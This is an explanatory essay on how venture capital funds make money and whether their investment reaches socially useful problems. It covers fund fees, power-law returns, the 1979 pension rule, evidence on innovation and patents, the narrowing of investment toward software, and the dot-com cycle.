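# Venture capital, AI startups and whether the money reaches socially useful problems

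## How a venture fund makes money

Venture capital is money that investors put into young private companies in exchange for shares. The companies usually have little revenue and nothing that a bank would accept as security, and most of them fail. Investors accept this because a few companies grow enormous, and a small stake in one of them can pay for all the rest. Apple, Amazon, Microsoft and Google all took venture money before they listed on the stock market. In 2026 most venture money goes to companies that build or sell artificial intelligence. Economists were already asking how much venture money reaches problems the public badly needs solved, such as housing, climate change and disease, and the size of the AI investments makes the question more pressing. Much of the answer depends on how a single fund makes money.

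Lerner and Nanda (2020) report in *Venture Capital’s Role in Financing Innovation* that under 0.5% of new US firms receive venture capital. People start more than 600,000 businesses in the US each year, while a few thousand companies raise venture capital for the first time. Venture backing is far more common among firms that go public. Of the 4,109 non-financial companies founded since 1980 that went public between 1995 and 2018, 47% had venture investors beforehand.

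### The partnership and its fees

A venture fund is a partnership with a fixed life, typically ten years. Nearly all of the money comes from limited partners, which are pension funds, university endowments and similar institutions that do not choose the investments. General partners run the fund. They find the startups, negotiate the price, often sit on the companies' boards, and eventually sell the shares. The limited partners commit a sum at the start and pay it in installments when the general partners call for it. *Venture Capital and Cleantech* (Gaddy, Sivaram and O'Sullivan, 2016) describes the usual pattern, in which a fund buys into ten to twenty startups during its first five years and spends the other five selling its shares.

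Venture funds often take years to return cash to their investors. By the middle of 2025, 53% of funds raised in 2019 had returned some money, according to the *VC Fund Performance* report for that quarter from Carta, which makes software for administering venture funds. Carta's *Q4 2025 VC Fund Performance* showed that about a third of the 2021 funds had done so by the end of the year.

Nearly every fund has the same lifespan, whether it invests in phone apps or in drugs that need a decade of trials. Lerner and Nanda suspect that lawyers drafting the early agreements copied the terms of property and oil partnerships, and that limited partners have since resisted longer terms because they fear paying fees indefinitely to a bad manager. Extensions of a year or two are common, but managers still have to sell by year ten or twelve, so a company that will become valuable in year fifteen is of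 little use to them.

General partners take a management fee, usually about 2% of the fund each year, and about 20% of the profits, which the industry calls carried interest. They collect carried interest only after the limited partners have their capital back. Shad and Dowd (2025), in *Fund Economics Report 2025*, drew on the records of some 2,000 private funds that use Carta and found that "2 and 20" was still the median for venture capital. Axios' deals newsletter, *Pro Rata*, reported from the same data that management fees at the cheapest quarter of funds had reached 1.5% by 2021. Shad and Dowd put the managers' own stake at a median of 1.7% of the fund.

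In *The Economics of Private Equity Funds*, Metrick and Yasuda (2010) used the records of 238 buyout and venture funds to estimate that about two-thirds of managers' expected revenue did not vary with performance. Lerner and Nanda, citing the same work, say that over $23 of every $100 that limited partners invest ends up with the venture managers. They conclude that because costs rise much more slowly than fund size, the management fee itself becomes a source of profit, which gives managers a reason to raise a bigger fund even if returns suffer.

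### Rounds, exits and why the money comes in stages

A startup sells shares in a series of funding rounds, starting with seed, then Series A, Series B and so on. When Gaddy and colleagues wrote, a seed round was typically $1 million or less, the next few were around $10 million each, and late rounds ran from $10 million to $100 million or more. The biggest AI rounds are now far larger than any of these. The fund gets its money out through an exit, which is either the sale of the startup to another company or a stock market listing. If there is no exit within three to five years of a major round, the investors are likely to write the company off and refuse it more money.

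Paying in instalments can make a project worth funding when paying for it all at once would not be. Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014) give an example in *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*. A project costs $110 to bring to market. It has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000 and is otherwise worth nothing. Its average value is $100, so nobody should fund it outright. Now suppose investors can run a test first. Nine times in ten the result is bad and they stop. One time in ten the result is good, and the chance of success rises to 10%. The project is then worth $1,000 on average, or $890 after the $110 cost. Since a good result comes one time in ten, the test is worth paying up to $89 for.

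A seed round is a test of this kind, and a Series A largely is too. This approach works only if the next investor funds the company after a good result. Investors sometimes leave the market all at once, and economists call this danger financing risk.

### A $200 million fund, worked through

A $200 million fund that charges a 2% annual fee for ten years collects $40 million in fees. That leaves $160 million, enough to put $8 million into each of 20 startups. Many funds would collect slightly less because they lower their fee in later years. The calculation also leaves out running costs, which Shad and Dowd put at about 1% of the fund over the first five years for funds above $100 million.

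If the limited partners hope to triple their money (a 3x multiple), they need to receive $600 million, of which $400 million is profit. The managers keep a fifth of all profit, so total profit has to be $500 million for the limited partners' four-fifths to reach $400 million. The fund must therefore collect $700 million from selling its shares. Since only $160 million went into companies, the twenty investments together must return about 4.4 times their cost to triple the limited partners' money.

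Ten of the startups return nothing. Six return what the fund invested in them, $48 million in all. Three return three times what the fund invested, another $72 million. Together these nineteen companies return $120 million, so the twentieth has to return the remaining $580 million, about 72 times the $8 million the fund put in.

The fund owns only part of that company. Founders and employees also hold shares, and each later round creates new shares, which reduces the percentage that existing shareholders own. Gaddy and colleagues used well-known examples to estimate that first-round (Series A) investors still own 12% at exit, with a range from 8% to 16%. At 12%, the company must be worth about $4.8 billion when the fund sells. At 16%, it must be worth $3.6 billion, and at 8%, $7.25 billion.

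Most funds miss the goal of tripling their money. The median fund raised in 2017 stood at 1.95x in mid-2025, according to Carta, and that figure includes the estimated value of shares the funds had yet to sell. Medians have since risen. Carta's *VC Fund Performance* for the first quarter of 2026 showed six quarters of steady gains for funds raised in each year from 2017 to 2024. Still, the same fund is worth examining with a lower target, keeping the other nineteen results unchanged.

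| Limited partners get back | Fund must collect | Last company must return | Multiple on $8 million | Value of that company, at a 12% stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1x (their money back) | $200 million | $80 million | 10x | $0.7 billion |
| 1.95x | $437.5 million | $317.5 million | about 40x | $2.6 billion |
| 3x | $700 million | $580 million | about 72x | $4.8 billion |

So a fund needs one company worth several hundred million dollars just to return its investors' money. The table is also relevant to the complaint about fees, because the managers' 20% share of profits exceeds their $40 million in fees only once the fund has collected more than $400 million, at which point the limited partners have received 1.8 times their money.

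The picture of one winner in twenty, with half the portfolio worthless, is roughly fair and may even be generous. Kerr and colleagues studied all US startups that raised a first early-stage round between 1985 and 2009 and found that about 55% ended at a loss. Only 6% returned more than five times the money invested, and that 6% produced about half of all the gross returns. The researchers had to guess the value of many quiet acquisitions and dormant firms, but the result held under a wide range of guesses. Levine (2014), a venture capitalist with no obvious reason to make the trade look worse than it is, reported starker figures in *Venture Outcomes are Even More Skewed Than You Think*. They came from Correlation Ventures, a fund that picks its investments by algorithm. Of more than 21,000 financings it counted from 2004 to 2013, 65% returned less than the money put in and about 4% returned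 ten times or more. Rising markets barely changed this. Levine (2019), in *The Markets Are Great . . . but Venture Outcomes Haven’t Changed Much*, reported that when the firm reran its data, almost two-thirds of financings in the previous decade had still lost money.

One or two companies bring in most of a venture fund's gains, while most of its investments lose money. Investors call this pattern the power law of returns. It would matter less if fund managers could spot the winners beforehand. Kerr and colleagues obtained the internal records of one large and successful venture firm, including the score that its partners gave each startup when they first invested. The correlation between a startup's score and the multiple of its investment that the firm eventually got back was 0.1. The spread of scores was statistically the same for companies that did extremely well as for those that failed.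 The result shows that the partners could not rank the startups they had chosen to back, but it doesn't show whether they could tell a good company from a hopeless one, because the records covered only startups that the firm had funded.

Google is the standard example. The venture firms Sequoia and Kleiner Perkins each invested $12.5 million in 1999, when Yahoo and AltaVista dominated search. When Sequoia sold its stake in 2005, it was worth more than $4 billion, or 320 times what the firm had paid. Another firm, Bessemer, passed on the deal and now publicly lists it among its mistakes.

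This pattern explains why venture investors worry less about failures than about missing a giant. A 2026 CFA Institute article reduces early-stage returns to three things investors control: the price they pay, the losses they avoid, and how often they hit an extreme winner of 20x, 50x or 100x. In the example fund, avoiding losses matters much less than finding an extreme winner. If the managers got their money back on five of their ten failures, the fund would receive $40 million more, and the last company would have to return $540 million instead of $580 million, a reduction of 7%. A second company that returned as much would nearly double the fund's proceeds.

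Anthropic, the AI company, is a current example of this. AngelList's *Is venture capital intrinsically cyclical* (June 2026) mentions in passing that companies like Anthropic make up a huge fraction of the value still held on AngelList, a platform through which individuals invest in startups.

### The sixty-million-dollar company

A firm that refits old apartment blocks to halve their heating needs might have loyal customers in one region, make a steady profit and be worth $60 million in eight years. The fund's 12% stake would then sell for $7.2 million, less than the $8 million it paid. Venture contracts often entitle investors to get their original money back before anyone else is paid, which would raise the fund's proceeds to $8 million, but that is still only about 1% of the $700 million the fund has to collect.

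If the fund held 12% of each of twenty such firms and none failed, it would bring in $144 million, and the limited partners would lose more than a quarter of their $200 million. For the fund to triple its investors' money with twenty equally successful companies, each would have to be worth about $290 million. The calculation doesn't include how many tenants stay warm or how many tonnes of carbon stay out of the air. Catherine Bracy bases much of her case against the industry on this feature of the power law.

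An investor who had paid only $1 million for a third of the heating firm would do very well out of a $60 million sale, so much of the problem is the size of the fund. The winner a fund needs grows in proportion to the fund. A $20 million fund that makes twenty bets of $800,000 needs a winner worth about $480 million, and a $1 billion fund that makes twenty bets of $40 million needs one worth $24 billion. Lerner and Nanda report that the median US fund shrank from $133 million in 2007 to $80 million in 2019, but capital is concentrated among the largest investors. Among venture investors active in 2018, the largest 50 had raised half of all the capital. Managers also earn more in fees when they raise more, so a fund that succeeds with modest companies will tend to be followed by one too big for them.

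### What the investor earns and what everyone else gets

Economists separate the private return on an investment, which is what its owners earn, from the social return, which is what it is worth to everyone. Part of the difference goes to customers, who often value a product at more than its price. Another part, called external benefit, goes to people who are not party to the sale. When a heating firm refits a block of flats, the landlord pays, the tenants save on fuel, and people across the city breathe slightly cleaner air without paying for it. Two startups with the same private return look the same to a fund, even if one does a hundred times more good.

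Innovators in general seem to keep very little of the value they create. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2.2% of the value their innovations created between 1948 and 2001, and that nearly all the rest had gone to consumers. Nordhaus counted only profits above an ordinary return on capital as the innovators' share, and inferred them from how profits moved with productivity across the economy. The estimate therefore depends on treating productivity growth as the result of innovation.

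Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, estimate how much the whole economy gains from each dollar of research and development (R&D). They imagine that the United States stops all R&D for one year and then resumes where it left off. The country saves a year's R&D spending, about 2.7% of national income, but reaches every later level of productivity a year late. Because income per person grows about 1.8% a year in the long run, this delay makes income about 1.8% lower in every future year. Future losses count for less than present ones, and at a discount rate of 5% a year, a permanent loss of 1.8% is worth 0.018 ÷ 0.05, or 36% of one year's income. Dividing 36% by the 2.7% saved gives a benefit of about $13.30 for each dollar of R&D.

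The $13.3 figure rests on the bold assumption that growth would stop if research spending did. But some improvements require no spending. Jones and Summers mention a Swedish ironworks whose productivity rose with no formal investment. If half of all growth happened this way, the figure would halve. Allowing for a twenty-year delay before research pays off lowers it to $4.9. Many ideas are useful only once they are built into new machines, and including the cost of those machines gives between $4.0 and $5.3. Other corrections raise the figure, because official statistics miss much of the improvement in the quality of goods and nearly all of the value of longer lives. Jones and Summers settle on about $5 as a conservative estimate.

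Their estimate doesn't show who keeps the benefit. But if firms on average earn back little more than they spend on R&D, they keep about a fifth of a total benefit of $5 per dollar spent, or about 8% of a total of $13.30. Nordhaus's 2.2% is lower partly because it leaves out ordinary profit.

These averages are not a reliable guide to any one startup. They cover all R&D, public and private, which amounts to 2.7% of national income, whereas venture investment has averaged under 0.3% since 1995. Companies also take some of their earnings from new products from rivals, in which case the social return can be lower than the private one. Jones and Summers argue that an extra dollar of R&D probably does about as well as the average dollar, because nobody can tell in advance which projects will succeed. As evidence, they cite the finding that venture partners' scores were useless for predicting success.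 This is a reasonable argument for spending more on research as a whole, but a much weaker one for venture capital, because fund managers do select companies by something they can see, which is whether the company could become worth billions to its owners. The external benefit does not necessarily rise with that potential value.

### Loans, project finance and the limits of equity

Most of what a society builds is financed without venture capital. Mortgages and construction loans pay for most houses. Power plants rely heavily on corporate borrowing and on project finance, in which lenders fund a single plant and are repaid from its electricity revenue. A lender earns only interest, however well the borrower does, so lending works only where failure is rare. If a bank lent $8 million to each of the fund's twenty startups and ten of them repaid nothing, the other ten would have to repay $16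 million each for the bank to break even.

Kerr and Nanda (2014), in *Financing Innovation*, give four reasons why loans suit new technology badly: nobody can estimate the odds of each outcome, the payoffs are extremely lopsided, the founder may know things that the financier doesn't, and much of what the firm owns is knowledge in its employees' heads, which a bank cannot repossess. They also caution that loans do finance some innovation. Companies had pledged about 16% of US patents as collateral at some point, and banks are an important source of money even for promising startups with nothing to pledge. The heating firm, with its steady profit and signed contracts, is a natural customer for a bank.

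Venture equity suits a narrow range of businesses. Lerner and Nanda argue that it works for those whose prospects are very uncertain at first but can be tested quickly and cheaply. Software is the typical example, since a small team can put a product in front of customers within months and see whether they want it. For a new battery material, success in the laboratory is a poor guide to the cost of making it by the tonne. Demand depends on that cost, so investors may have to pay for a factory to find out whether the material will sell. Biotechnology is also slow, but funds still like it because the system of drug approval and reimbursement lets investors estimate fairly well what a drug will earn if its trials succeed.

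Charles River Ventures is an example of how venture investment has narrowed. Its first fund, raised in 1970, backed 18 companies, including an electric-car maker, a supplier of pig-farming systems and a firm working on birth control for dogs. By December 2019, about 90% of its listed investments were in information technology. That may well have been the right choice for its investors, since software deals earned 24% a year before fees between 1991 and 2019, compared with 17% for hardware and 13% for healthcare.

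### Three questions to put to any case

The size of a venture boom in a socially useful field is therefore a poor measure of the good it did. Judging that requires knowing what the companies made and for whom. A fund marketed as a housing or climate fund may hold mostly software companies.

One also has to ask what would probably have happened without the money, which is much harder to establish. Venture-backed firms outgrow others, but fund managers look for firms that are about to grow, and some of those would have found the money elsewhere. Researchers have occasionally found a way round this problem. Bernstein, Giroud and Townsend, whose work Lerner and Nanda summarise, studied what happened when a new airline route made it easier for investors to visit a company they already owned shares in. The companies did better afterwards, which is decent evidence that investors' attention helps,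 but it doesn't show the effect of their money.

These companies may also have lacked something other than money. The heating firm might be short of trained fitters, or of landlords willing to pay for savings that go to their tenants. A builder may have no land with planning permission, and a battery company may have no customers at the lowest price it can offer. If a fund gave any of them another $8 million, the same obstacle would still be there when the money ran out.

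## What the 1979 pension rule did for innovation

American venture capital was a small business until the end of the 1970s. Sequoia and Kleiner Perkins were already investing in semiconductors and computers, but most of the country's pension money was out of their reach. A federal law, the Employee Retirement Income Security Act, required managers of private pension funds to invest with the care of a "prudent man", which they took to rule out all but very safe investments. Early in 1979 the US Labor Department ruled that managers could take into account how diversified the whole portfolio was. A pension fund could now put a small share of its money into venture capital, even though many of the startups would fail. According to Lerner and Nanda, the first allocations were very modest, but the pool of pension money was so large that the industry grew very quickly.

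Kortum and Lerner (2000), in *Assessing the Contribution of Venture Capital to Innovation*, used the 1979 rule to estimate how much invention venture money produces. By their account, investors put $424 million into new venture funds in 1978, 15% of it from pension funds. In 1986 investors put in more than $4 billion, over half of it from pension funds.

Venture money and inventions tend to rise together, but that alone doesn't show that the money causes the inventions. A breakthrough such as the microprocessor attracts investors, and it would lead to a burst of patents even without venture funds. To isolate the effect of the money, economists look for a change in its supply that has nothing to do with the state of technology. They call such a change a natural experiment because it roughly resembles handing out money at random. The 1979 rule is a candidate because the Labor Department was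 interpreting pension law, and nobody has suggested that it did so in response to advances in computing.

### Twenty industries, before and after

Inventors in US manufacturing filed about 44,900 successful patent applications in 1979 and 33,900 in 1984, while venture investment in manufacturing rose nearly eightfold. Patents were hard to enforce in those years, which probably discouraged companies from applying for them. Simply comparing the years before and after 1979 would therefore give a misleading picture of the rule's effect on innovation.

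Kortum and Lerner therefore compared twenty manufacturing industries with one another between 1965 and 1992. Fund managers specialise, and new ones take years to train, so most of a sudden increase in funding goes to the industries where managers already invest. An industry that had a lot of venture capital before 1979, relative to its corporate research spending, should have received more of the pension money whether or not its ideas were improving. If venture money produces patents, patenting should have risen more in that industry than elsewhere.

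Computing and paper are at opposite ends of this comparison. Venture investment in makers of office and computing machines rose from $288 million in 1975–79 to $3.3 billion in 1980–84, in 1992 dollars, while investment in paper stayed at $3 million. Successful patent applications in computing were about 4,900 in each period, while those in paper fell by 15%. Comparing only two industries can easily mislead, though, and by the late 1980s paper had nearly caught up. Kortum and Lerner used all twenty industries and allowed for government-funded research, lasting differences between industries, and differences between years.

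Kortum and Lerner treated the inventive effort in an industry as R + bV, where R is corporate research spending, V is venture investment and b is the number of corporate dollars that one venture dollar is worth. If b is 1, the source of the money makes no difference. SSTI, which follows technology policy in the American states, quoted their published estimate that a venture dollar was about three times as potent as a corporate dollar in producing patents. Venture investment averaged about 2.9% of corporate research spending from 1983 to 1992, so for every $100 of corporate research there was $2.90 of venture capital, equivalent to about $8.70 of corporate research. Dividing 8.7 by 108.7 gives 8%, the share of industrial innovations that Kortum and Lerner credited to venture capital in that decade.

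The estimate is very uncertain, and the true multiple could be well above or below three. In an earlier draft, Kortum and Lerner put the multiple at about six and the share at 15%. One of their methods gave a multiple of 14. Another, which also tried to correct for the effect of new technology on corporate research, gave a result statistically indistinguishable from zero. They blamed their crude proxy for corporate research, and they may have been right.

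The experiment itself is also open to doubt because the personal computer took off in the early 1980s, in an industry that fund managers already knew well. Patents there might have held up without any pension money. Kortum and Lerner tried to reduce this problem by measuring each industry's venture share only up to 1975. That works if an industry's early-1970s promise had faded by the 1980s, which is hard to believe of computing.

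Venture capital also tends to bring in other funding. Between 1988 and 1993, Kleiner Perkins invested $39 million in mobile communications companies, which raised about $250 million from corporate partners over the same years. Counting only the $39 million makes venture capital look more productive than it is.

In *Venture Capital and Innovation*, Masako Ueda and Masayuki Hirukawa questioned whether venture capital causes innovation or follows it. A 2008 Bloomberg BusinessWeek column on their work, *Does Venture Capital Spur Innovation?*, summarized the result as money following innovation and added that venture capital might even slow innovation down. The order of events is also weak evidence of cause, because a fund may invest in a company it expects to invent something, and a company that patents less after raising money may have shifted from inventing its product to selling it.

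### Choosing good firms and making firms good

Fund managers could increase innovation in two ways. They might choose companies that are about to do well, or they might help the companies they choose do better by sitting on the board, finding executives and pressing for decisions. Choosing well helps only if the company could not have raised the money elsewhere.

Bernstein, Giroud and Townsend, in *The Impact of Venture Capital Monitoring*, separated the effect of monitoring startups from the effect of picking them by looking only at companies that funds had already chosen. Their sample covered 22,986 American startups between 1977 and 2006. New airline routes shortened the round trip between a startup and its lead investor in 1,131 cases, by an average of 126 minutes, while nothing else about the pair changed.

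One of the companies was Anesta, a drug developer in Salt Lake City whose investor, Flagship Ventures, was in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The fastest flight between them stopped in Chicago until 1988, when Delta started flying direct from Boston. Bernstein and colleagues compared the change in Anesta's patenting with the change at companies whose travel times stayed the same. These included Systemed, another Salt Lake City drug company, whose New York investor had always had a direct flight. If Systemed had also begun to patent more in 1988, the cause would probably have been something in Salt Lake City.

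After a new airline route opened, startups produced 3.1% more patents, and each patent received 5.8% more citations from later patents. The chance of listing on the stock market in a given year rose by about one percentage point. Most of the change came one to two years after the flights began, and mainly from shorter trips for the lead investor, who does most of the supervising. The results held for routes that airlines opened because of a merger or a new hub, which no startup or venture firm could have brought about. Bernstein and colleagues could not observe investors' visits, but 86% of the 306 venture investors they surveyed agreed that direct flights increase the time investors spend at their companies.

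This is among the most convincing evidence on venture capital, and the effects are small. But they are the effects of only a few extra visits, not of everything an investor does for a company. Investors who could not visit easily already spoke with companies by phone and sat on their boards.

*How Resilient is Venture-Backed Innovation?* (Howell, Lerner and colleagues, 2020) provides the best evidence on the quality of venture-backed inventions. It matches venture records to 2.68 million patents granted to US firms between 1976 and 2017. Of the patents that companies applied for while they had venture backing, 22% were among the most-cited 10% of all patents from the same month, and 2.9% were among the top 1%. Venture-backed patents also drew on a wider range of fields and cited more academic research. These findings don't show whether venture funding improved the inventions, since funds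 that only picked brilliant scientists would produce the same figures.

Venture funds make about 30% fewer early-stage investments in a recession. Within the same technical field, venture-backed patents are normally 2.5 times as likely as others to be in the top 1%, but only twice as likely during recessions. The patents of companies that applied in both good times and bad did not get worse, so the drop must have come from a change in which companies were patenting. Howell and colleagues concluded that funds turn to safer startups when they fear money will run short. They found no such drop among startups that had raised a round in the six months before the recession began. In a revised version of the paper, *Cycles, Clusters, and VC-Backed Innovation*, they traced the swings to early-stage investments in startup hubs.

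So the choice of companies has a large effect on the inventions that come out of venture portfolios, and the airline route study shows that investors also improve the companies a little. Neither study can show how many of the best companies would have found money elsewhere.

### What a patent count leaves out

All of these studies measure innovation mainly by patents, which can mislead. Startups may patent more just to impress investors, or because they fear investors will share their ideas with others. Kortum and Lerner checked for this with 530 companies in Middlesex County, Massachusetts, 122 of them venture-backed. The venture-backed companies had more patents, which later inventors cited more often, and they went to court more often over trade secrets. A company that was simply patenting everything would have less reason to defend trade secrets, so the extra patents are unlikely to come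 only from a greater willingness to patent.

The connection between patents and innovation in general is loose, however. Matt Clancy's research review, *Can we learn about innovation from patent data?*, draws on his post "Patents (weakly) predict innovation".

The link between patents and social value is looser still. A patent lets its owner stop other people from using an invention, so companies apply for patents on things that will make them money. A patent on a more addictive slot machine counts as much as one on a malaria vaccine, and if later inventors cite both equally, they get the same quality score. Bernstein and colleagues defend citations partly by pointing to research in which one more citation per patent went with a 3% higher market value for the firm, but market value measures the private return. Patent counts can also miss useful innovations, since a builder who works out how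 to put up flats in half the time may have nothing to patent.

Some of the pension money clearly reached a public problem. Venture investment in drug companies rose from $136 million in 1975–79 to $1.9 billion in 1985–89, in 1992 dollars. In the later period, it made up 18% of all venture investment in manufacturing. But patent counts don't measure how many patients benefited.

### The money narrows

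Kortum and Lerner studied only manufacturing, where companies rely on patents most. Venture investors have since moved much of their money elsewhere. Twenty years later, Lerner and Nanda did not dispute that venture capital spurs innovation, but they raised three concerns about it. The first was that it now funds a very narrow range of technologies.

From 1985 to 1989, 42% of US venture investment went to hardware, a category that included energy, instruments and semiconductors. Software and services together received nearly as much, and medical companies received most of the rest. By 2015–19, software and services had taken much of hardware's share. The medical share had hardly changed, but it now came from a smaller group of specialist funds.

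Charles River Ventures moved in the same direction. Its first fund held just under $6 million, and only eight of the 18 companies it backed had anything to do with communications, information technology or human health. The other ten included companies involved with pig farms and dogs, and a maker of high-strength fabric for balloons. In 2019, health care, materials and energy together made up about 5% of the companies in the firm's portfolio.

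Charles River's first fund may make early venture capital look more varied than it was, though. In the early 1970s, when the firm was investing in pig farming, makers of computers and communications equipment received about two-thirds of the venture money that went to manufacturers, judging by Kortum and Lerner's figures. Venture capital was already concentrated, and part of the move from hardware to software may be a move from computers to the programs that run on them. The categories also overlap. Lerner and Nanda point out that Uber is a software company, a transport company and a consumer service.

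Patents give another measure of concentration. Lerner and Nanda sorted the patents filed from 2008 to 2017 by technical class. Among patents filed by venture-backed companies, the ten largest classes held 48%, compared with 24% for the ten largest classes among all other patents. This is strong evidence that venture capital is narrow, but the data cover a single period, so they do not show that it became narrower.

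The returns explain why investors would want to move from cleantech to software. Between 1991 and 2019, software deals returned 24% a year before fees, while cleantech deals in the same index returned 2%. A dollar invested in each and continually reinvested would have grown to about $390 in software and about $1.73 in cleantech. Nobody earned exactly that, because funds take fees and the index covers every deal in a category, but pension funds comparing the two would soon have chosen software.

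### Cheap experiments

Lerner and Nanda attribute the gap in returns to how fast investors can learn whether a product will work and sell, which is quick in software and slow in clean energy. The amount of money needed matters less. The World Intellectual Property Organization, or WIPO (2020), notes that venture investors will spend large sums on expanding a company that has already proved itself, and that many social networks and business software firms have raised hundreds of millions of dollars. Investors are much less willing to spend such sums to find out whether a product works at all.

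Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, whose work Lerner and Nanda summarise, studied what happened when starting a software or internet company became much cheaper. The example from Kerr and colleagues, in which a test of a risky project is worth up to $89, shows why this changes which companies get funded. If the test costs $100, nobody runs it and the project is abandoned. If founders can rent computing power by the hour and run the test for $10, the same project is worth $79 more than it costs, on average. A battery startup's test costs as much as it did before, so the startup becomes less attractive compared with software startups.

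Ewens and colleagues found that investors responded by backing less proven founders and ideas. Many adopted "spray and pray", in which a fund puts a little money into a large number of startups, supervises them lightly and waits to see which do well. This was probably a gain for software, since people with unusual ideas and no track record had a better chance of getting a first investment.

Lerner and Nanda also worry that venture investors govern companies less closely than they used to. Investors once demanded large stakes and often replaced the founders, but in the 2010s they competed for the best startups by offering "founder-friendly" terms. Lerner and Nanda find this puzzling, because a fund could have won a deal by offering a higher price and kept its control. They suggest that first investments may now be too small to justify much attention, and that the mutual funds and other outsiders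 who moved into late rounds have little experience of running startups. By one estimate, such outsiders supplied more than three-quarters of late-stage funding between 2014 and 2016. The founders of Uber, Theranos and WeWork raised enormous sums with little oversight before they lost their jobs. If shorter flights improve companies by letting investors visit, companies probably do worse when investors supervise them less.

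Lerner and Nanda's remaining concern is that a few large investors decide what gets built. A small early-stage fund cannot finance a company all the way to a sale, so it has to guess what the big funds will want to buy into later, and their preferences shape even the first round. Counting newcomers such as the Japanese technology investor SoftBank, the top 50 investors had 68% of the capital. Lerner and Nanda also found that, of the 265 partners at the 50 largest venture firms who held board seats, about nine in ten were men and over 90% lived around San Francisco, Boston or New York. They acknowledge that it is uncertain how much this distorts the choice of companies. Male and female investors seem to favour different startups, but nobody has measured how that affects the direction of innovation.

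### Newer evidence on the narrowing

Lerner repeated the argument in the Kenan Institute's *Enhancing the Resilience of Venture Capital* (2024), again blaming short fund lives and the low cost of learning about software. He also reported that, among American companies founded after 1968 that went public after 1978 and still trade, those with venture backing accounted for 92% of research spending in 2020. The narrowing matters because few new public companies will do research in a field that venture funds ignore.

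In *Declining Patent Reliability and Venture Capital Reallocation*, Schultz (2025) asks instead whether changes in patent law drove venture capital away from the life sciences. Between 2004 and 2017, the Supreme Court and Congress made patents harder to obtain, easier to cancel and more difficult to enforce, and the share of US venture investment going to patent-intensive industries fell from over 50% to 28%. The explanation is plausible for medical devices, whose share halved, but less convincing for the whole shift. One of the decisions Schultz lists, *Alice*, was aimed at software patents, yet the money went to software. The Innovation Alliance, a group that campaigns on patent policy, has publicised the work. The life sciences figures also depend on how companies are categorised. Schultz reports that pharmaceutical startups fell from 7% of venture investment to under 1%, whereas Lerner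 and Nanda found that drug and device companies together had about the same share in 2015–19 as in the late 1980s.

Carta's *Have VCs Fallen in Love With Different Industries After the Boom* provides the clearest sign of a shift away from software. Between 2021 and 2023, subscription business software fell from 38% of venture investment to 30%. Energy rose from 2.5% to 10.2%, hardware rose from 5.3% to 10.2%, and biotechnology reached 17.2%. Such large changes in two years are hard to reconcile with a steady shift towards software. But total investment was much lower in 2023 than in 2021, so some of the change reflects how sharply software investment had fallen, and a few large late-stage rounds accounted for part of energy's gain.

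## How the internet boom and bust changed what was funded

Venture money comes in waves. *Venture Capital Booms and Startup Financing* (Janeway, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2021) lists booms in electronics in the 1960s, in personal computers and biotechnology in the 1980s, in clean energy in the mid-2000s and in cryptocurrencies from 2016 to 2018. Economists have most closely studied the internet boom, which began around 1995 and collapsed in 2000. The stock market affects even a fund that keeps its investors' money for ten years, because the fund eventually has to sell its companies, and the price depends on what stock market investors will pay.

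### How the cycle turns

An upswing usually begins with rising share prices. When the public will pay a lot for young companies, more startups can list on the stock market, and those that would rather sell to a larger company can hold out for a higher price. The annual totals of American listings and the first-day gains below come from Jay Ritter, an economist at the University of Florida, as published by PBS, which left out shares offered below $8. Ritter's counts of technology listings come from Voronoi's *The Dotcom Boom and Bust in One Chart* and may follow slightly different rules.

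| Year | All listings | Average first-day rise | Technology listings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 366 | 20% | 205 |
| 1996 | 572 | 16% | 276 |
| 1997 | 391 | 14% | 174 |
| 1998 | 267 | 22% | 113 |
| 1999 | 446 | 71% | 370 |
| 2000 | 333 | 57% | 261 |
| 2001 | 78 | 14% | 24 |
| 2002 | – | – | 20 |

In 1999, shares that a company sold to investors at $20 were worth about $34, on average, at the end of their first day of trading. The gain went to whoever had bought at $20, but the higher price also raised the value of the shares that venture funds still held. The boom was uneven, with listings falling by more than half between 1996 and 1998 before the public rushed back to buy shares.

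Funds cashed in their shares some months later, because early investors usually agree not to sell right after a listing. Janeway and colleagues report that venture funds paid out less than $4 billion in the third quarter of 1999 and more than $20 billion in the first quarter of 2000. The Nasdaq, the stock index that includes most technology companies, peaked that March. Eli Ofek and Matthew Richardson, the economists who compiled the payout figures, connect the timing of the crash to the end of these no-sale agreements, which let insiders sell all at once. Some of what venture funds earned in those months was therefore money that later shareholders lost.

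Large payouts make limited partners want to invest more. They have little to go on except past results, which come from investments made seven to ten years earlier. In 1999, a pension fund's venture returns mostly reflected startups from the early 1990s. Payouts also shrink the share of a limited partner's portfolio in venture capital just as it wants that share to grow, so it promises more to the next fund. General partners take three to five years to call in what limited partners have promised, so money promised at the top of a boom is still arriving after the crash. Work by the finance professor David Robinson confirms that payouts respond to share prices more strongly than capital calls do, and that heavy fundraising tends to precede poor cash flows.

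When share prices fall, the same process works in reverse. Technology listings dropped from 261 in 2000 to 24 in 2001, so funds could sell few companies and had little to pay out. Falling share prices can also push limited partners above their target for venture capital, even if they haven't bought any more of it. Suppose a pension fund aims to keep 15% of its portfolio in venture funds, and holds $15 million of every $100 million there and the rest in shares and bonds. If the rest loses 40%, it falls from $85 million to $51 million. Venture managers revalue their companies slowly, so the venture holdings are still valued at $15 million, which is now 23% of the portfolio. The pension fund will make no new commitments for a while, however good the new startups are.

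### What extra money does to prices

Startup prices also rise in a boom, but money and better opportunities tend to arrive together, so it is hard to tell which pushes prices up. *Money chasing deals?* (Gompers and Lerner, 2000) addresses this problem by looking at buyout funds, which borrow heavily to buy established companies. Limited partners often decide how much to put into buyout and venture funds at the same time, so large inflows to one usually coincide with large inflows to the other. But the prospects of an old manufacturer have little to do with those of a new software company, so if startup prices rise when more money goes into buyout funds, the likely cause is the money.

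Gompers and Lerner studied more than 4,000 startup valuations from 1987 to 1995. They found that a doubling of commitments to venture funds raised startup prices by 7% to 20%, after controlling for the companies' characteristics and the level of the stock market. The effect was largest in states that already had the most venture activity, as one would expect if many funds were competing for the same companies. The data end as the internet boom begins, so they show how new money affects prices but not how far prices rose in 1999.

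A fund that invests $8 million in a startup worth $40 million after the round gets 20% of it. If the price is 20% higher, the same $8 million buys 16.7%, and the company has to be worth 20% more at the exit for the fund to earn as much. The higher price shifts wealth from investors to founders, and the public may neither gain nor lose. The public has more at stake if extra money also changes which companies get funded.

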